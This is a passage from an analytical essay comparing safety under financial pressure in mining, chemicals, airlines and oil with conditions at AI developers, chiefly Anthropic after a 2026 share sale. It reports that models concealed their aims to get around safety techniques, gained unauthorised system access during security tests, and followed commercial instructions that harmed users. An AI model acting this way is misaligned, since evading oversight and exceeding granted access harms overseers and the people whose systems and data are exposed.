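Union mines had fewer of the injuries that are hardest to hide and more of those that are easiest to hide. This pattern would appear if union mines were safer but also reported more of their injuries. A study that counted only total injuries would have concluded that unions made mines more dangerous. The estimate for deaths is imprecise because only 75 miners died at union mines. Its confidence interval runs from 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths.

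The safety benefit of unions was concentrated in larger mines. In the largest quarter of the sample, union mines had 30 percent fewer traumatic injuries than nonunion mines, but there was no clear difference in the smaller half. Small mines may have too few workers to run an active safety committee. The difference in traumatic injuries became clear only after 1998.

Morantz had to compare union mines with non-union mines. She could not rely on fixed effects, because only 166 mines gained or lost a union and more than half of those went through a major disruption at about the same time. Her results understate the benefit of unions if miners are more likely to join one where the work is dangerous, but overstate it if the operators who spend least on safety also fight hardest to keep unions out. Unions also seemed to become more effective over the period, but this could be because the share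 of mines with a union fell from 18 to 9 percent and the mines that stayed unionized may have been unusually well run.

Caskey and Ozel provide the best evidence that unions weaken the effect of financial pressure. Among companies that just met their earnings forecast, they found that injury rates were about 6 percent lower where unions were stronger, which is about half the 12 percent gap between these companies and others. The true protection may be larger if union members report minor injuries more fully, as they do in coal mining.

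Unions are more common in some industries and states than others, so other differences between workplaces could explain any link between unions and safety. Chatterjee and colleagues found no clear sign that unions protect workers from cash pressure after a company breaks its loan conditions.

### Responsible Care

Industries sometimes write their own safety rules. The American chemical industry's trade association made compliance with its Responsible Care code a condition of membership. Chief executives must sign annual reports on their firms' safety, and plants must audit themselves. At regional meetings, the heads of leading firms press others to comply.

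Critics doubted that such a code could work without serious penalties. A firm with a poor record could join to improve its reputation and change little, and careful firms would then gain nothing by remaining members. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported evidence that Responsible Care attracted poor performers and that membership did not reduce their pollution.

Accidents may be different. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied nearly 3,000 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members, but members' plants may have been more dangerous to begin with.

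To separate the effect of the code from the kind of firm that joined, the researchers looked for something that encouraged firms to join but had no other influence on accidents. They chose the share of a firm's toxic releases that were hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required firms to cut these pollutants, so a firm with a high share could meet Responsible Care's pollution goals at little extra cost and was more likely to join. If such firms also had fewer accidents than their other characteristics would predict, the code was probably the reason.

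By this method, membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. For accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the code, the reduction was 86 percent. Both results were significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents could have been due to chance.

The estimates are probably too large. They imply that without the code, members would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times the rate at other plants. They also imply 6.7 process and code-related accidents per 100 plants, which is impossible because those accidents are a subset of the 4.3. A simpler method that matched members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, still close to 30 percent, but matching cannot account for hidden differences between the firms.

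The method also assumes that a firm's mix of pollutants affects accidents only through membership. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that equipment for cleaning air before it leaves a plant has little to do with preventing explosions. But firms that release different pollutants probably run different processes, some of which are more dangerous than others.

If the code did reduce accidents but not pollution, the firms' own interests may explain the difference. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can sometimes prevent one by being more careful. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that reducing pollution often requires expensive equipment and may earn the firm nothing. A voluntary code may work best where safety already saves the firm money, and be least reliable when the firm is short of money. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran recommend using such codes alongside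 regulation, not in place of it.

### Airline boards and chief executives

A firm's leaders decide whether to spend scarce money on safety, so their quality might matter. In *Flying safe*, Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker (2025) studied 372 airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. Airlines had fewer accidents when their directors held more professional and academic qualifications and when their chief executive had been in the job longer. They had more accidents when their directors sat on many other companies' boards. The analysis controlled for the airline's profit, debts, maintenance spending and size the year before.

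The estimates imply that an airline would have about twice as many accidents if each director sat on one more outside board, and nearly 60 percent fewer if its directors averaged half a qualification more. Yet before any adjustment, directors averaged 1.94 qualifications in years with an accident and 1.95 in years without one. The apparent benefit of qualifications therefore depends almost entirely on the adjustments.

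Those adjustments rest on little data. Only 107 airlines had information on their boards, and the fullest analysis used 489 yearly records to estimate the effects of more than twenty characteristics. Khadivar and colleagues report using fixed effects, which would compare each airline only with itself over time. But they also estimate the effect of a country's law having come from English common law, which such a comparison could not do because a country's legal origin never changes. The results seem to depend at least partly on differences between airlines, which good airports or strict regulators could also explain.

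The result for chief executives is more modest. Doubling a chief executive's time in the job was associated with about 17 percent fewer accidents, though this was significant only at the 10 percent level. The result fits the case of Millstone, where the savings came years before the shutdown, because an executive who stays longer is more likely to face the consequences of neglected maintenance. Accidents could also shorten executives' time in the job, if airlines replace their chief executives after a series of accidents.

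National law enforcement had a clearer link with safety, in a much larger sample of about 6,400 yearly records. Each additional point on a ten-point scale for the rule of law was associated with 14 percent fewer accidents, and each additional point for the efficiency of the courts with 17 percent fewer. As in other international comparisons of airlines, national wealth could explain much of this link.

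Holding finances constant shows whether well-governed airlines are safer than others with similar finances, but not whether they stay safe when money runs short. Testing that would require checking whether low profits increased accidents less at airlines with better boards. Rose made a similar comparison by airline size and found that the link between profit and safety was weaker at large airlines. However, large airlines differ from small ones in their access to credit as well as their management, so better management may not explain the result.

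### BP and Exxon

Another approach is to compare firms that sold the same product in the same market. BP and ExxonMobil both refined oil in the United States and were very profitable, but BP had a far worse record of violations after the Texas City explosion.

OSHA began a national programme of refinery inspections in 2007. Between June 2007 and February 2010, it cited refiners for 851 wilful violations, and BP accounted for 829 of them, or 97 percent, according to *Sen. Franken asks BP to explain OSHA violations* by the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom. All of BP's violations were at two refineries, one in Texas City and one in Toledo, Ohio.

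The 97 percent figure exaggerates the difference between BP and its competitors. OSHA classed 760 of BP's violations as "egregious", a category in which it can count every instance of the same fault separately, so the same defect on 100 valves can count as 100 violations instead of one. Without the egregious violations, BP would still account for 69 of at most 91 violations, or at least three-quarters.

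Inspectors also scrutinised BP more closely. OSHA carried out 17 inspections at Texas City in about four years. Many other refineries were outside the national programme. Borkowski (2010) reports that 23 were exempt because they had joined a voluntary safety scheme, 55 were in states with their own regulators, and 12 were still waiting for an inspection.

Even so, extra attention probably does not explain everything. OSHA officials said BP had failed to fix the kinds of problems that led to the Texas City explosion, even after inspectors pointed them out. At Toledo, BP corrected faults in one part of the refinery but left similar ones in another. Texas City had four more fatal accidents after the explosion.

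After its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon created a safety management system that covered contractors as well as its own staff. The national commission on BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster praised this system. But the Belfer Center at Harvard criticised the commission for not comparing the two companies' leadership, systems and culture in detail. The commission's praise is therefore weaker evidence than a study of how each company behaved when budgets were tight.

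Exxon's system did not always work, either. In 1998, six years after the company introduced it, an explosion at its subsidiary's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers. In 2011, OSHA found nearly two dozen violations at Exxon's refinery in Baton Rouge, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety risks underscored by violations at ExxonMobil refinery* (2011).

The two companies also differed in ways unrelated to their safety systems. BP, for example, had inherited a refinery in poor condition at Texas City. A disaster is said to have reformed Exxon but did not reform BP, though the two disasters were of different kinds. The comparison still suggests that competition in the oil market did not force refiners to run their plants as BP ran Texas City, but it cannot show which part of Exxon's management accounts for the difference in safety.

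OSHA's head said that safety failings in refining went beyond BP. William Reilly, co-chairman of the Deepwater Horizon commission, took a similar view of offshore drilling because two large contractors, as well as BP, had made serious mistakes. "I reluctantly conclude we have a system-wide problem," he said, as quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Panel*.

### Alcoa under Paul O'Neill

Alcoa, the American aluminium producer, is the usual example of a firm that became safer and more profitable at the same time. Paul O'Neill made worker safety his first priority when he became chief executive in 1987. By the company's figures, injuries that caused lost workdays fell from 1.86 per 100 workers to about 0.2 by 2000, while profits multiplied several times.

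The fall is too large to dismiss, but the company recorded these injuries itself. When a chief executive cares intensely about the injury rate, managers have a reason to hide injuries. O'Neill seems to have recognised this danger. In 1996 he dismissed a senior executive after accidents at a Mexican plant were not reported to headquarters. The dismissal gave managers a reason to be honest, but the episode also showed that bad news did not always reach headquarters.

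Injury rates also fell across American industry in the 1990s, and Alcoa's profits rose partly because it grew by buying competitors. Alcoa was already safer than the average American manufacturer when O'Neill arrived, and a company with a good safety record and plenty of money can run a campaign that a struggling one could not.

Aluminium prices fell sharply in the early 1990s, so researchers could test whether O'Neill's methods protected Alcoa's workers from cash pressure. They probably did if serious injuries kept falling at Alcoa's plants through the slump but not at other aluminium producers. Comparing the company's first and last years under him cannot show this.

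## Do AI developers resemble the firms in these studies?

People who think AI companies should learn from older industries usually point to aviation. Hunt (2020), in the UC Berkeley white paper *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, looked to aviation for lessons about AI safety standards. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, highlights Hunt's account of a measured approach that begins with uses not critical to safety. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, notes that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents, and thinks AI companies could learn from how airlines came to share data and cooperate.

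These writers are mainly interested in how flying became safe, but others argue that competition could make AI less safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a race to the bottom among AI developers and proposes compulsory insurance, because insurers would insist on minimum precautions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the same danger but recommends that developers work together on safety research. It quotes OpenAI's charter, which expresses concern about development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious, noting that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can offset competitive pressure, so the effects of that pressure have to be established in each setting.

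Nobody appears to have measured how commercial pressure affects safety practice at AI developers, as Rose did for airlines and Cohn and Wardlaw did for listed companies. For now, one can only ask whether AI developers work under the conditions that mattered in other industries.

### Plenty of cash, but enormous commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest developer to examine because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It made an operating loss of $567 million, but only because of $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

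Anthropic has plenty of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that before its share sale, the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The studies of indebted mines and struggling airlines therefore have little bearing on Anthropic today. The independent companies that bought nuclear reactors are a closer match because they also had plenty of money and stood to gain a lot from higher output.

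That could change quickly. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing. This is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly fast, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. If Anthropic missed certain payments, it could also be in default on other agreements. These commitments work much like debt, so if demand fell sharply, Anthropic could come under cash pressure much sooner than its current bank balance suggests.

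### What does a delay cost?

The resemblance is easier to see with production pressure. Metal mines injured more workers when high metal prices made each hour of lost output more expensive. Rapid growth similarly makes time valuable to an AI developer.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for a new model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If the delay set that growth back by a full month, the company would take in about $1.8 billion less each quarter. The actual loss was probably smaller, because existing models kept earning money and one late model need not delay everything else.

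The delay shows that Anthropic sometimes gives up progress for safety. But the company also had a commercial reason for this delay, since someone who stole the model could have used it without paying. A delay that protected only outsiders would be a harder test of Anthropic's willingness to give up progress for safety.

A developer may also lose more from a delay than a mine does. A mine that closes can dig the same ore later, but an AI developer that pauses can lose customers to a rival that kept working. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue. Mills reports that it also warned that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safeguards.

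Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that chief executive Dario Amodei promised, when the shares began trading, that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Mowshowitz thinks the October filing shows that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would delay one unsafe model but not slow its general pace. Outsiders will learn which view is right only when safety requires an expensive delay that rivals do not share.

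### Shareholders with little power

Listed companies have quarterly forecasts to meet, and in Caskey and Ozel's study, those that only just met theirs had about 12 percent more injuries. Among other AI developers, SpaceX went public in June, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI should do so in 2027.

Anthropic's managers have unusual protection from impatient shareholders. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh shareholders' interests against the interests of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

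Nobody knows how well this will work at such a scale. Huamani notes that few public benefit corporations are listed and that those are much smaller. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. The founders also have a personal stake in the share price. Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion before the sale to $22.7 billion by the first afternoon of trading. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to philanthropy, but the pledge is voluntary.

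Research on other companies does not clearly favour this structure. Injuries fell after private equity firms took companies off the stock market, which suggests that freedom from quarterly forecasts can help. But Zhang found more injuries when large shareholders were distracted, and shareholders who can be outvoted have less reason to pay attention. Anthropic may also need more money for computing, and would then have to please investors even if they have little voting power.

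### Can customers see how safe a model is?

AI companies argue that safety helps them sell. According to EconoTimes, Amodei argued in a September 2026 essay that developers can succeed commercially while competing on safety. This requires customers to be able to recognise a safe model, or at least notice an unsafe one.

Some customers of AI developers can probably judge what they buy. About 250 customers each paid Anthropic more than $10 million over twelve months, according to Rijo, and a customer that spends that much can afford to test the product. These customers are more like airlines choosing an aircraft than passengers choosing an airline. When a crash raised doubts about their product, aircraft makers lost more of their share value than airlines did.

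Ordinary users have a harder time judging how models differ in safety. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) tested eight models in simulated situations where commercial instructions conflicted with users' interests. In general, the models were no less likely to follow such instructions when the harm to the user would be critical than when it would be minor. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had no catastrophic failures. The test shows that models can differ in ways that matter to users, but someone using a company's chatbot seldom sees the instructions behind it. The test's ranking of models is also out of date, since Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.5.

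Unlike a drug maker, which can test its own pills, an AI developer may not know how safe its model is when it comes to the gravest dangers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result".

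Amodei's argument is therefore most convincing for failures that customers notice, such as a model deleting a company's files, and much weaker for rare disasters that mainly hurt people other than the customers. A model's good record in everyday use could be as misleading about the risk of such disasters as the falling injury rate was at Texas City.

Critics doubt that companies will act on the dangers they describe. Huamani reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Others question why Anthropic dwells on catastrophe while presenting itself as the solution. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

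### Who would pay for a catastrophe?

Shavell's theory predicts that a firm will take too little care when the harm it can do exceeds its assets. Anthropic looks better by this standard than almost any firm in the studies. Its shares were worth $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, which would cover about 270,000 deaths at $6.5 million per life, the value used in the coal mining calculation. The cash it held before the share sale would cover about 20,000 deaths.

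The first figure is too generous because the shares would fall after a disaster, just when victims needed the money. Neither figure is reassuring for a company that warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Liability can give a rich developer good reasons to prevent accidents on the scale of an air crash or even Bhopal, but it cannot make any company pay in full for a disaster that kills millions, and no one would be alive to sue after human extinction.

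A developer might also escape paying for smaller disasters. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid, a court would have to divide the blame among the criminal, the developer and whoever failed to secure the grid. A developer gains less from taking care if it expects to bear less of the blame.

Compulsory insurance could fill part of the gap, but Nolan reports that Anthropic warns the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers would also have to judge how careful a developer is, and Shavell doubted they could always do this even for reactor operators. Limited cover might still help, because an insurer that could lose a few billion dollars has a reason to check basic precautions.

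### Inspectors inside the company

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would voluntarily give six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

Constant access avoids one problem found at drug factories, where Indian plants did much better when they knew inspectors were coming. METR has also published a result that Anthropic's critics could use. In November it estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason may be sound, but readers outside the company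 cannot check it.

The comparison with bank examiners also has limits. Examiners work for governments that can penalise or close a bank, while METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot fine it. The safety gains at inspected factories and heavily fined mines came from regulators with legal powers, so they are weak evidence about what a non-profit can achieve when a company invites it in.

Anthropic also has its own safety policy, with extra rules that apply once AI greatly accelerates its research. On 2 November it told investors that it might "imminently" reach this threshold, and eight days later it said that it had, based mainly on what it expected from future models. Making this announcement shortly before a record share sale is some evidence that the company takes the policy seriously. But a developer's own rules, like the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, may be least reliable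 where following them doesn't benefit the developer.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers risks to investors at length and risks to everyone else very little, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Experience in mining suggests that such a document should include safety records. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, listed mining companies report their safety citations and deaths, so investors can compare companies, which long warnings about what might go wrong do not allow.

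### Why AI developers are hard to study

There is no agreed definition of an AI accident. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and viewed somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. An aviation researcher would probably call these events incidents rather than accidents, but no common rule requires every developer to look for them and report them in the same way. As with airlines, the most candid company could therefore appear less safe than the others.

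Even a perfect count would cover very few firms. Five large AI developers observed for five years would provide 25 firm-years, compared with 726 in Rose's study of airlines. Comparing each developer with itself over time would not help much either, because a company whose revenue has grown twelvefold in a year, and whose products have changed almost as quickly, is hardly the same firm. Hunt also identifies AI's faster development cycles and the difficulty of seeing how a model works as differences from aviation.

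The closest thing to direct evidence is a laboratory game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed in a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This suggests that a developer's position in the race could matter as well as its finances. But the game made unsafe development faster by design. It doesn't show how often real developers face that trade-off, or whether their managers would respond as the participants did.

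Researchers could learn more by measuring precautions instead of accidents, for example how many days developers test each model before release. They would then need an event that strained the finances of some developers but not others, and a sudden shortage of computing might be one. It would hurt developers that rent computing at short notice more than those with long contracts or their own data centres, much as the 2007 credit crisis hurt companies whose debts were about to fall due. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than computing under its long contracts. There are so few developers, however, that such a study might have to compare two or three companies with two or three others.
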